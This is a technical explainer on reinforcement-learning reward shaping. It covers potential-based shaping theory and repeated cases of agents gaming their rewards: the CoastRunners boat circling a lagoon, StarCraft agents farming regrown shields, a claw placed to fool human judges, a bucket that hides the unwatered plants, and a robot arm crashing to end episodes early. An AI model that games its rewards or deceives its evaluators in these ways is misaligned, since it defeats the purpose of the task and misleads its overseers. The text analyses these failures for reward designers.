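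The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movements to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to the researchers' account, which Dharna and colleagues reproduce, it still scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than anyone could score by completing the course normally.

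The targets were part of the game's own scoring, which was designed for people who already knew they were in a race. OpenAI did not add them to help the agent learn, although DeepMind (2020) presents them as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. A designer who uses an existing score as the reward can therefore include a repeatable progress reward without deciding to. Dharna and colleagues also note that the reward function alone would not have revealed the problem, which depended on the lagoon and on targets that reappear.

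*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) reduced the boat race to a few tiles. The agent steers round a small track for 100 steps. It loses 1 point on every step and gains 3 whenever it enters an arrow tile moving clockwise, as the arrow points. Its true score, which it never sees, is its clockwise motion minus its anticlockwise motion.

An agent can also step back and forth, entering the same arrow tile on every second move. Over a 100-step episode it earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50, and Leike and colleagues say that proper laps earn the same amount. Because the two are tied, the agent has no reward incentive to prefer laps, and two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, both learned to step back and forth. Moving between two tiles is probably easier to discover than a whole lap. The penalty of 1 per step doesn't affect the choice because both policies use all 100 steps.

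In CoastRunners, the agent could beat human scores by circling, so a slightly larger reward for finishing might not have been enough. In the gridworld, any small advantage for real laps would break the tie, though an agent might take a long time to learn from a very small one.

### Shields that grow back

In the strategy game StarCraft II, an agent can get into a loop without moving in circles, by collecting reward from the same enemy repeatedly. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) presents 14 small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side and the game's built-in program controls the other. The agents share a reward for the damage they deal, each enemy they kill and winning. If time runs out, the battle counts as a defeat.

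Some units have shields, which absorb damage before health does and can regrow if the enemy stops attacking. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard rewards, before the environment rescales them, as 1 for each point of health or shield removed, 10 for a kill and 200 for a win. Agents can therefore earn as much as a win gives by letting shields regrow and removing 200 points of regrown shield. *SMAClite* (2023) notes that the rescaling should keep returns between 0 and 20, but that shield regrowth can push them above 20.

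Samvelyan, who saw the result first-hand, told Dharna and colleagues that when the agents could have killed a shielded enemy, they repeatedly let it recover and then damaged it again.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes the same behaviour with a different algorithm, MA-Trace. MA-Trace mastered every battle in the challenge except one, where three Stalkers face five Zealots. The Stalkers shoot from a distance and the Zealots are stronger at close quarters, so the Stalkers have to shoot, retreat as the Zealots approach and shoot again. In the training run shown, the agents were soon winning almost every time, but then their average return began to rise quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable.

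This is stronger evidence of a flawed reward than the bicycle example. The agents had already learned to win, so lack of skill can't explain why they stopped winning. With further training, they switched from the policy the designers wanted to one that scored higher. Someone tracking only the average return would have mistaken this for a major improvement.

Dharna and colleagues mention that the exploit was later patched but do not say how. The MA-Trace result came two years after the challenge appeared, which suggests that the patch either fixed only part of the problem or did not reach everyone who used the environment.

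Removing the progress rewards causes other problems. The challenge also offers a sparse reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, which makes shield farming pointless. But the MA-Trace researchers considered most of the battles prohibitively hard to learn from wins and losses alone. Jakob Foerster, another of the challenge's creators, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments without shaping in which the reward rose because the agents had learned to run out of the area where they controlled their units. StarCraft's built-in program then took over and fought well enough to win. The designers fixed this by changing how the environment handled its boundary.

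### Monsters that keep coming

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must descend through many levels, retrieve an amulet and return to the surface, an achievement called Ascension. Ascension is too rare to be the only reward, so researchers often train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or reaches a deeper level.

Dharna and colleagues report that in the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monster after monster. Each monster is new, so such an agent never collects the same reward twice, unlike the boat in the lagoon. But killing a weak monster on an early level still earns points even after it stops bringing the agent closer to the amulet.

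Even an enormous completion reward would be worth almost nothing at the start, because T is very large and the chance of surviving to the end is tiny. The realistic alternative to camping is to go one level deeper, which offers some points but a greater risk of dying and losing all future ones.

It is hard to tell how much of the camping was due to the score and how much to lack of ability. A player too weak for the next level is right to stay for a while and kill monsters to become stronger. The designers needed to give the agent a reason to leave once it was strong enough. The level reward in Pokémon Red, which gives less after the team reaches a certain strength, is meant to provide one.

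### Progress that never happened

In all these cases, the reward was for real progress and became a problem because the agent collected it repeatedly. Hitting the first target in CoastRunners moves the boat along the course, and damaging a shield brings the enemy closer to defeat. A different fault occurs when the measure of progress can rise without the agent making any, so that even the first reward is a mistake.

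The usual example is a robot arm that Popov and others (2017) trained to stack one toy brick on another. As the story is commonly told, the reward depended on the height of the brick's underside, which should rise when the arm lifts the brick. The arm instead turned the brick upside down, which put the underside about one brick's height above the table, as high as if the brick were stacked on another of the same size. Flipping the brick therefore earned about the same reward as stacking it, and was much easier.

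Leike and colleagues built this kind of fault into another gridworld. An agent has to water tomato plants, each of which has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. Its reward is the number of tomatoes that look watered. If the agent moves to the cell that contains a bucket, it puts the bucket over its head and sees every plant as watered, though the bucket does not change the plants. A2C and Rainbow both learned to use the bucket and earned high rewards while doing badly on the true score, which counts the tomatoes that are actually watered.

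Human judges can make the same error as an automatic measure. Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment in which people watched short clips of a robot claw, all filmed from a single angle, and chose the one in which the claw looked closer to grasping an object. The agent learned to place the claw between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth, without changing the reward scheme.

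A designer can tell the two faults apart by checking whether the agent is actually closer to the goal when it first receives the reward. If it is, the fault is that the agent can collect the reward again. If it is not, limiting the number of rewards will not help.

### Paying once

The simplest remedy for repetition is to reward each item only once per episode. In the original example, this reduces the value of the loop from 9.5 to 0.9, so finishing becomes worthwhile. The agent still doesn't take the direct route, because going round once and then finishing is worth 4.2, compared with 3.7 for going straight to the goal. It therefore finishes ten steps late, for the same reason that agents in the 4-Door grid took the longer path with more keys and doors.

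In CoastRunners, if each target gave a reward only once, the agent would earn nothing more from the lagoon after three hits. The same rule would have no effect in NetHack unless the designer rewarded each kind of monster once, rather than each individual monster. The rule's effect therefore depends on how broadly the designer defines an item. If the definition is too narrow, an agent can collect many rewards for the same thing, as when flowers and water produced endless "new" screens in Pokémon Red.

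Some tasks also require the agent to repeat its work. Tomatoes dry out, so an agent rewarded only for the first watering of each plant would have no reason to water it again. In the boat-race gridworld, if each arrow tile gave a reward only once, the agent would earn nothing after the first lap, although every lap counts toward the true score.

The agent's observations also need to include what it has already collected. Otherwise, the same tile gives a reward on one visit and none on the next, and the agent can't tell the two cases apart. It then learns something like an average of the two, so it overvalues empty tiles and undervalues full ones.

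### Paying only for a new maximum

Where progress is a quantity such as distance or depth, the designer can reward the agent only when it beats its best value so far in the episode. The bicycle would get a reward for coming closer to the goal than it had before, but nothing for a second trip round the same circle. In StarCraft, the agents would get a reward only when the enemies' combined health and shields fell to a new low, so they would get nothing extra for removing shields that had regrown.

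However, this method leaves the agent without guidance after a setback. Suppose the Zealots' shields regrow by 50 points while the Stalkers retreat. The next 50 points of damage bring no reward, even though the agents have to deal them to win. Retreating is part of what Samvelyan and colleagues describe as the only winning strategy, which is to lead the Zealots around the map and kill them one at a time. Each retreat would create another stretch without reward, the problem progress rewards are supposed to solve.

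Rewarding only new maximums also works poorly in tasks where the agent has to turn back. Rewarding NetHack agents for the deepest dungeon level reached would stop them from camping, but it might teach them to rush downwards and die. Even a successful agent would get no reward for carrying the amulet back to the surface, which is half of the journey. The agent must also observe its previous best to know what will earn a reward.

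A sensor with random errors sometimes reads too high, so an agent can also set a new record by staying still and waiting for a high reading. This is less harmful than a loop that keeps earning reward, because records become rarer as the best value rises. But after one very high reading early in an episode, the agent may get no reward for real progress until it passes that level.

### Charging for reversals

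The designer can take back a progress reward when the agent undoes that progress, instead of withholding the reward the second time. The bicycle would then lose reward for riding away from the goal, and the boat in the gridworld would lose 3 for backing off an arrow tile. Over an episode, the boat would lose about 100 by repeatedly stepping on and off a tile, but would still gain 50 by doing laps. The agent does not have to remember which rewards it has collected, and unlike the rule about new maxima, this one rewards it again for regaining lost progress.

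The penalty for losing progress has to match the reward for making it. If the penalty is too small, the agent may still gain by repeating the loop, and if it is too large, an agent that is likely to slip back can do better by never advancing. Discounting also reduces the weight of a penalty that comes later than the reward. If the agent in the original example loses its reward of 1 five steps after each time it collects it, the endless loop is still worth 0.46. That is far below the 3.7 for finishing, but it could matter in a design with a smaller or more distant completion reward. The next section explains a theorem on potential-based shaping that shows how to set the penalty so that the agent gains nothing from the loop.

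An agent may also have to move away from the goal to get round a wall, and a penalty for lost progress lowers its reward at each step away. The agent regains the same amount on the other side, so the best policy need not change, but an agent that learns by making small adjustments to its policy may stay at the wall. In StarCraft, subtracting reward for regrown shields would likewise penalise a necessary retreat at first.

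A penalty for undoing progress has no effect when the agent never undoes any. The targets in the lagoon reappear by themselves, so the boat never undoes its earlier hits. A penalty would work only if the designer measured the boat's position along the course instead of counting targets. NetHack has the same problem, since killing another monster does not bring the previous one back.

None of the three rules prevents the arm from collecting reward by flipping the brick, because one flip sets a new maximum and the arm never has to turn the brick back. The designer has to measure something else, such as the height of the brick's centre, which stays almost the same when the brick is upside down. Even then, the arm could raise the centre of an oblong brick by standing it on end. Checking that the brick is the right way up and resting on the other one would rule out both tricks, but it would come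 close to rewarding only the finished stack, so the arm would have little to guide it there.

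## Progress rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

When the agent received −1 five steps after each reward of 1, the ten-step loop was still worth 0.46 because of discounting. Slightly different rewards remove this remaining gain. Suppose that, with γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.99 when it makes progress, −0.01 on each of the next four steps while it keeps that progress, and −1 on the fifth step, when it loses it. The discounted rewards for each circuit then add up to exactly zero. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the general rule behind these amounts.

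### The theorem and its two halves

The designer first assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In this formula, γ is the discount factor the agent applies to all its rewards. In the loop, Φ is 1 while the agent holds the progress and 0 otherwise.

The sufficiency half of the theorem is that adding a reward F of this form does not change which policies are optimal. The necessity half is that any other added reward that depends on the states and the action will make a suboptimal policy score best for some environment and task reward. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Lu, Schwartz and Givigi, 2011) proves both halves for games with several players. In these games, the potentials preserve the Nash equilibria, which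 are sets of policies in which no player can gain by changing only its own.

Ng and colleagues claim that the theorem's conditions are necessary "unless further assumptions are made about the underlying MDP" (Markov decision process, the standard name for an environment with states, actions and rewards). A designer who knows the environment may therefore find other safe rewards. The courier's ordinary checkpoint rewards, for example, fail the theorem's conditions, but driving to the exit is still the best policy in the base case because the street leads past every checkpoint. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises the full set of reward changes that preserve the optimal policies of a given task.

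The theorem also requires some conditions on the task. If γ is below 1 and the episode never ends, a bounded potential is enough. Without discounting, every policy must eventually take the agent to a final state that it can't leave and where it earns no more reward, as Klassen (2016) explains in lecture slides.

### Why the payments cancel

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted sum of the added payments is

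[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + γ^(N−1)[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_(N−1))].

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so the two cancel. The second bracket also contributes +γ²Φ(s₂), which cancels against the third, and the same happens at every later state except the last. If G is the return from the task's own rewards, the agent's total return is therefore

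G + γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because every episode starts at s₀. If the episode never ends, γ^N Φ(s_N) shrinks towards zero as N grows. If it does end, the designer can set Φ to zero at every end state. In both cases the total is G − Φ(s₀), so every policy's return changes by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. The terms cancel in each possible run, so the result also holds for the average over runs when some events are random.

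The same sum, started at any later state s, gives

Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s),

where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and Q′ is the same quantity with the payments added. Klassen notes that this holds for every policy and not only for optimal ones, so the payments also preserve near-optimal policies. A policy that falls 0.5 short of the best return with shaping falls exactly 0.5 short without it.

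### The courier gives back its checkpoint rewards

In the courier game, let Φ be the number of checkpoints reached, or zero once the episode has ended. We keep C = 10 and λ = 0.1 and leave out discounting. The courier gains 1 at each of squares 3, 6 and 9. It loses 3 when it enters the exit, because Φ falls from 3 to 0. If it parks at square 9 instead, it loses the same 3 when the episode ends.

| Policy | No progress reward | Ordinary reward, p = 1 | Potential-based reward |
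|---|---|---|---|
| Finish | 10.8 | 10 + 0.8 + 3 = 13.8 | 10 + 0.8 + 3 − 3 = 10.8 |
| Park at square 9 | 1.1 | 1.1 + 3 = 4.1 | 1.1 + 3 − 3 = 1.1 |
| Park at square 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The potential-based rewards differ from the ordinary ones only in the final deduction, which leaves the courier with no gain from collecting three checkpoints and then giving up. Without that deduction, parking at square 9 is worth more than twice as much as staying at the start.

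The repayment also removes some useful guidance. Under the ordinary reward, driving to square 3 and parking there scores 2.7, compared with 2 for not moving, so even a learner that uses only each episode's total return is rewarded for setting off. With the potential-based reward, the same drive scores 1.7. Shaping changes every policy's return by the same constant, so any local optimum in the original returns remains. The payments mainly help methods that estimate the value of each state or action, because these can learn from the reward at square 3 before the repayment arrives.

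### Steps that pay in a loop that doesn't

Klassen illustrates the treatment of loops with four positions in a row, followed by a goal. Each move between positions gives a reward of −1, entering the goal gives 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a forward move gives 2 and a backward move still gives −1. The agent gains 1 each time it goes forward and back, so it can earn more than 100 by repeating this enough times.

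If the four positions have potentials 0, 3, 6 and 9, a forward move still gives a reward of 2, but a backward move gives −4. Going forward and back then gives −2 in total, as it did before the designer added any shaping reward. Fouad Bahrpeyma's review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, with literature searches up to August 2026, warns against the common claim that a loop generates no shaping reward. Single steps in a loop can still give positive shaping reward, but no policy can raise its total shaping reward by looping.

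With discounting, an agent can gain shaping reward by going round a loop. A loop of k steps that starts and ends in state s yields (γ^k − 1)Φ(s), which is positive if Φ(s) is negative. Negative potentials are common, because designers often use minus the distance to the goal. At Φ = −10 and γ = 0.99, an agent that stands still receives 0.99 × (−10) + 10 = 0.1 per step, or a discounted total of 10 if it stands there for ever. An agent that walks to the goal, where Φ is 0, also receives a discounted total of 10 in shaping rewards, plus the reward for reaching the goal.

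Designers sometimes drop the γ and reward the agent with Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The terms then no longer cancel under discounting, and the agent can again gain reward by looping. The 0.46 in the opening example came from this omission.

### Where the episode ends

In practice, designers most often break the condition on the term γ^N Φ(s_N), which the agent can affect because its actions decide where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two end states, each reachable in one step from a state with potential 0. The first has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With shaping, reaching the first gives a reward of 1,000γ and reaching the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the first whenever γ exceeds 10/99, or about 0.1, even though its task reward is 0.

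Grześ's later solution is to set Φ to zero in whatever state the episode stops, so the agent loses its accumulated shaping reward on the final step. His earlier suggestion, to give no shaping reward on that step, doesn't solve the problem because the agent keeps the potential of the state just before the end. A courier that parked at square 9 would keep its 3 points, as it does with ordinary checkpoint rewards.

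This includes time-outs, which are easy to overlook. Suppose the designer gives the courier a potential of 4 per checkpoint and sets it to zero at the exit and on parking, but forgets that an episode also ends when the fuel runs out. A courier that finishes gains 12 from the checkpoints, loses 12 when the episode ends and scores 10 + 0.8 = 10.8. A courier that passes square 9 and then drives back and forth near the exit until its fuel runs out keeps the 12, so stopping just short of the goal is now the best policy. It is still the best with γ = 0.99, scoring 12 × 0.99²⁰ = 9.8 against 10.8 × 0.99¹¹ = 9.7 for finishing.

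The mistake can go unnoticed while the potential is small. At a potential of 1 per checkpoint, running dry would earn the courier only 3, so it would still finish. Without discounting, the best policy changes only when the potential exceeds 3.6 per checkpoint. A designer who raised it above that to speed up learning would see deliveries stop for no obvious reason.

A state can be an end state in one episode and an ordinary state in another. If time runs out while the courier is at square 10, Φ has to be zero there for that episode, but if the courier drives on, the square can keep its usual potential. Grześ also shows that, without discounting, all end states can share the same non-zero potential, since this adds the same constant to every policy's return. With discounting, a shared positive potential would reward early endings, because γ^N shrinks as the number of steps N grows.

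The same mistake can create a new equilibrium in a game with several agents. Grześ considers a game in which two agents together receive +10, +9 or −10. The −10 outcome is not an equilibrium, because the first agent could get +9 by changing its opening move. But if the game stops after two moves and the −10 state keeps a large enough potential, neither agent has a reason to avoid that state.

### The same learning from different starting values

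Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (2003) showed that a designer can often get the effect of these shaping rewards without changing the reward function. It compared two Q-learning agents that each store an estimated value for every action in every state. One agent receives the shaping rewards, while the other instead starts with estimates that are higher by the potential Φ(s) in each state s.

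After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate by a fraction of the error

reward + γ × (best estimate in the next state) − (current estimate).

The first agent's reward includes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The second agent's best estimate in the next state is higher than the first agent's by Φ(s′), and its current estimate is higher by Φ(s), which adds the same γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its error. If both agents have the same experiences, they make the same updates throughout training, and their estimates always differ by Φ(s).

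Whether they also behave the same way depends on how they choose actions. Φ(s) raises the estimates of all actions in a state equally, so it doesn't change the choices of an agent that considers only the differences between estimates. Such agents include those that always take the action with the highest estimate, those that occasionally take a random action instead, and those that use the common softmax rule, which gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability.

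Wiewiora concludes that, when there are finitely many states, designers should set the starting values and leave the reward unchanged. He extends the result to Sarsa and related methods, which also learn from the difference between successive estimates. Bahrpeyma cautions against applying the result to arbitrary learning rules or to neural networks. In a network, one update can change the estimates for many states, and a designer usually can't set each starting value separately.

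The equivalence helps explain the rule about end states. Q-learning gives an end state a value of zero because nothing can follow it. A designer who uses starting values therefore never gives an end state a nonzero potential by accident.

A potential that leaves the best policy unchanged may still slow learning if it sets the agent's starting values too low. Wiewiora notes that the agent can then need exponentially many steps, relative to the number of states and actions, to find the goal even once. With optimistic starting values and no random events, it needs only polynomially many. Adding a positive constant to the potential of every state except the end states doesn't change the best policy, but it raises all the starting values and can change how the agent explores.

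Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. With shaping, the best action in every state is then worth exactly 0 and every other action is worth less, so the agent has no distant reward to trace back. A designer who knew these values would not need to train the agent, but an estimate may be enough. In a grid where each move costs 1 and succeeds 80 per cent of the time, Ng and colleagues estimated the value as minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. In a version where the agent has to collect four flags in order before it reaches the goal, they estimated it as

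−t(5 − n − 0.5)/5,

where t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly and n is the number of flags collected. The 0.5 assumes that the agent is on average halfway to its next target.

### Potentials that change during training

A designer may want to revise the potential as the agent learns, for example by using the agent's own improving estimates. Bahrpeyma credits Devlin and Kudenko with extending the theorem to this case in 2012. The payment at step k becomes

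F = γΦₖ₊₁(s′) − Φₖ(s).

The reward must use the same value for a state's potential when the agent leaves that state as it used when the agent arrived, even if the potential has since been revised. Suppose the potential of a checkpoint doubles from 1 to 2 while the courier is driving from square 4 to square 5. Without discounting, the courier received 1 at square 3, receives another 1 on this step because of the revision, and loses 2 when the episode ends, so the total is still zero.

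The result's guarantee depends on what determines the revisions. If they follow a fixed timetable, including the time in the state is enough. If they depend on the agent's own estimates, Bahrpeyma argues, the guarantee applies only to a much larger process whose state includes those estimates, so it does not ensure that the original task keeps its optimal policies. This is his analysis of where the 2012 argument applies, not part of Devlin and Kudenko's theorem.

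### Turning any advice into a potential

People often find it easier to say which actions are good than to give every state a number. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning any such advice into a shaping reward. While the agent trains, the method learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), for states and actions, using the advice with its sign reversed as the reward. The differences between successive values of Φ become the agent's shaping reward. They claimed that the best policy would stay the same as long as Φ started at zero.

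In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020), Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, showed that this claim is wrong. When a potential depends on the action as well as the state, the shaped value of an action is Q(s, a) − Φ(s, a), so the agent has to add Φ back before it compares actions. The 2015 proof added back the starting value of Φ at every step, but it should have added back the current value.

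Φ is constructed so that, once it has settled, Φ(s, a) equals the discounted Φ of the next state and action minus the advice. The shaping reward γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) therefore equals the advice on average. An agent that ignores Φ when it chooses actions receives the advice as an ordinary reward, with no protection against bad advice.

Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.3 and an adviser that gave 1 for each move away from the goal. From a square next to the goal, entering it is worth 1, while moving away and back forever earns advice worth 1/(1 − 0.3²) = 1.10. The agent failed to learn the best policy with the 2015 method, even when the researchers made it explore more, but learned it with the corrected rule.

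The correction also made good advice useless. When the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal, the corrected agent learned more slowly than one with no advice. With positive advice, Φ keeps falling while the agent learns, so the agent adds back a more negative number than the one that shaped its earlier rewards. This discourages the recommended actions.

The researchers' alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its ordinary values, Q, and the advice values, Φ, separately, and picks the action with the highest Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls to zero over a set number of episodes, so the advice can't influence the final choices. Good advice sped up learning in a 20 × 20 grid and in a cart-and-pole balancing task. With bad advice in the small grid, the agent still found the best policy.

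In the small grid, however, the researchers chose the speed of the decay to suit the advice. The bad advice stopped influencing the agent after 5 episodes, and the good advice after 50. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess the right speed.

### Bonuses that the agent can keep

Intrinsic motivation bonuses reward an agent for exploring, usually for reaching unfamiliar states, and they can change the best policy. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents with one such bonus tend to seek out risky situations, which researchers call "dancing with skulls". One way to keep the best policy unchanged is to subtract each bonus later in the episode, so that its net value is zero.

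*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that neither such schemes for cancelling a bonus later nor Behboudian and colleagues' fading weight outperformed the plain bonus in Montezuma's Revenge. Long episodes may be part of the reason. To cancel a bonus of 1 after 1,000 steps at γ = 0.99, the scheme has to subtract 1/0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 23,000.

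Forbes and colleagues' method lets the agent keep a bonus unless it would change which actions are best. An action that is optimal for the task must stay tied with the other optimal actions, and every other action must stay strictly below them. For a suboptimal action, the method adds the following correction to the bonus F:

min(0, V_E − Q_E + V_I − γV_I(s′) − F − ε).

V_E is the best task return from the current state, and Q_E is the task return after the action. V_I is the future bonus available from the current state to a policy that is optimal for the task, and V_I(s′) is the same quantity from the next state. ε is a tiny positive number.

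Suppose that V_E is 10, Q_E is 9, and V_I and γV_I(s′) are both 2. Taking the action lowers the task return by 1, so its bonus can be at most slightly less than 1. The method leaves a bonus of 0.5 unchanged but cuts a bonus of 3 to 1 − ε, because the larger bonus would make the action look better than the best one. A corresponding rule raises the bonuses of optimal actions where necessary.

The total bonus can thus depend on what the agent does, unlike with potential-based rewards. This doesn't contradict the necessity half of the theorem, because the correction uses the values of the particular task. In practice the agent has to estimate those values, and its estimates may be poor early in training. According to Bahrpeyma, the guarantee also assumes that training ends with stable policies. Forbes and colleagues report that their method outperformed both the plain bonus and the earlier corrections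 in one famously difficult game, Montezuma's Revenge.

### Replay buffers, learned critics and rescaled rewards

Most current systems add components that the original theorem doesn't describe. Bahrpeyma names replay buffers, learned critics and reward normalisation as places where practice often diverges from the guarantees.

A replay buffer stores past steps so that the agent can learn from them again. A fixed potential causes no difficulty, since the shaping reward for a stored step never changes. When the potential changes, one way to update the stored shaping rewards is to recalculate both terms of each with the current potential. This gives valid potential-based shaping for that moment. However, the agent then works through a series of slightly different problems, and the theorem doesn't cover how well it learns from them.

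Alternatively, a program may update only the potential of the arrival state and leave the departure term unchanged. The progress rewards then no longer cancel. Suppose the courier's potential rises from 1 to 2 per checkpoint after the program has stored some episodes. A move between squares 9 and 10 now earns 6 − 3 = 3, although the courier passes no checkpoint. The agent would learn from these records that driving back and forth near the exit earns a large reward.

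A critic is a learned estimate, usually a neural network, of how much return to expect. The theorem still describes the best policy, because it concerns the task and not the learning method. But if the potential keeps changing, so does the target the critic is trained to match, and Bahrpeyma finds that the theorem for changing potentials does not address the effect of this. Even with a fixed potential, details that make no difference to the best policy can affect how a network learns. Bahrpeyma cites experiments by Müller and Kudenko in which adding a constant to the potential measurably improved deep reinforcement learning.

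Reward normalisation rescales rewards to keep them in a convenient range. Dividing every reward by the same positive number leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, but a divisor that changes during an episode can change it. If the courier gains 3 points while the divisor is 1 and the matching 3-point deduction comes when the divisor is 2, the courier loses only 1.5 points and keeps a net gain of 1.5.

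Subtracting an average reward from every step can do more damage, even without a progress reward. A courier that finishes in 12 steps with a return of 10.8 earns an average of 0.9 per step. If the program subtracts 0.9 from each step, finishing is worth 0. Parking at once takes one step and is worth 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so it becomes the better choice. The subtraction is harmless in a task that never ends, but here it penalises every step and so favours short episodes.

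### Learning speed, early behaviour and the task itself

The theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Bahrpeyma finds only partial results on speed. In one, Laud and DeJong count the decisions between an action and the next informative reward. If this number is small, learning time is polynomial in the size of a critical part of the task instead of the whole task. In another, Gupta and colleagues prove that particular shaping choices reduce the experience an agent needs when it also receives exploration bonuses. Neither result covers every potential a designer might choose.

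The theorem also doesn't cover how the agent behaves before it has learned the best policy. Suppose the potential overestimates the value of a state by 300, and each update removes a tenth of the error. Even if all the other estimates are correct, each action in that state needs 55 updates before its error falls below 1. Until then, the agent may keep returning to that state. In a game this wastes training time, but a robot that keeps returning to the top of a staircase may be destroyed in a fall before the estimates improve.

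Potential-based shaping preserves the best policy of the original reward, even when that reward is bad. With λ = 2 and no progress reward, the courier scores 26 for finishing and 40 for staying at square 0. Any potential that is zero at every end state changes both returns by the same amount, so no such potential can make delivery the better choice.

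## Completion rewards: how large, and what they do to the end of an episode

At λ = 2, a larger completion reward can make delivery the courier's best policy, which no potential can do. Without a progress reward, raising C from 10 to anything above 24 would be enough. In general, the size needed depends on what else the agent could do.

### What finishing has to beat

Suppose the agent is T steps from the goal. If it finishes, it receives the completion reward C, which discounting reduces to γ^T C, and other rewards on the way with a discounted value of P. Let W be the highest return it can still get without finishing. Finishing is the better choice if

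γ^T C + P > W.

The condition for loops is the special case where W comes from looping forever. W can also come from stopping early, failing on purpose or waiting for the time limit.

Rewards that the agent has already collected do not affect the choice between finishing and parking, because it keeps them either way. In the base case, a courier at square 9 has already earned 3 checkpoint points. Finishing from there adds C + 0.8 and parking adds 1.1, so any C above 0.3 makes finishing the better choice. A designer who makes C larger than all the progress rewards together may be setting it much higher than the task needs. But an agent that often fails on the way to the goal needs a larger C, as it does with loops.

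### A bonus of 100 that is worth 0.7

Discounting can reduce a large completion reward to almost nothing. Suppose an agent receives 100 for reaching a goal 500 steps away, and 1 for progress every five steps. The table gives the discounted values of these rewards at the start of the episode.

| γ | Completion reward | Progress rewards | Completion reward's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
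| 0.999 | 61 | 78 | 44% |
| 0.995 | 8 | 36 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 19 | 3% |

Even if the completion reward's share is small, finishing is still the best policy when the progress rewards all lie on the way to the goal and nothing else gives reward. But at γ = 0.99, one additional progress reward near the start is worth more than the completion reward, so the agent may take it even if that puts the goal out of reach. Kwon and colleagues' robot made this kind of choice when it took the nearer flag and then ran out of time. At 50 steps from the goal, the same completion reward is worth 61, so it strongly affects late decisions but hardly affects early ones.

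The designer can raise either γ or C. At γ = 0.99, C would have to be about 9,200 to be worth 61 from 500 steps away. *Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL With Hybrid Actions* (2025) describes the same dilemma in a system that learns from stored data how to set ventilators. Its final reward depends on the number of days a patient spends off the ventilator. When the weight on this reward was too high, the short-term rewards became irrelevant. When the weight was lower, the agent did not credit its early actions with the final reward unless γ was high. A high γ can make value estimates much noisier, especially where data are scarce.

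The researchers' alternative was to give the final reward in instalments, one at each step. Instalments usually encourage an agent to prolong the episode. The researchers considered them acceptable for a reward based on ventilator-free days, because that reward falls to zero as the episode approaches its maximum length. They rejected them for a reward based on mortality because that reward does not fall in this way.

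### Failing early to save on costs

Suppose each step gives a reward of −0.1, the goal is 100 steps away, the completion reward C is 5, and the agent can end the episode at any time by crashing. Without discounting, reaching the goal gives a total reward of 5 − 10 = −5. Crashing on the next step gives −0.1, so the best policy is to crash immediately.

If F is a penalty for failure and c is the cost of a step, finishing is better when

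C + F > c(T − 1),

which here means that C and F together have to exceed 9.9. Discounting makes it harder to meet this condition with C alone, because the agent pays the costs before it receives the reward. At γ = 0.99, C would have to exceed 16.9. A failure penalty of 4.4 would also be enough with C at 5, because an agent that crashes at once pays it almost in full. If the penalty is very large, however, an agent that still crashes often may do best by staying where it is until time runs out.

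*BaRC* (2018), which trains simulated robots with a penalty on every step, explicitly assumes that from every state, ending at the goal has a higher expected reward than ending in failure. Where that assumption is false, a penalty meant to save time encourages the agent to fail quickly, as *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (2025) warns.

In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), an agent may have learned to crash to end the episode early. A simulated robot arm has to reach a goal among pillars, with a penalty of 0.05 per step and another that depends on its distance from the goal. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the episode, and the agent trained without an extra safety term ended up colliding every time. The paper does not explain the collisions, but an early crash would have stopped both penalties. The researchers then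 let the arm pass through the pillars and penalised it 0.2 for each step inside one.

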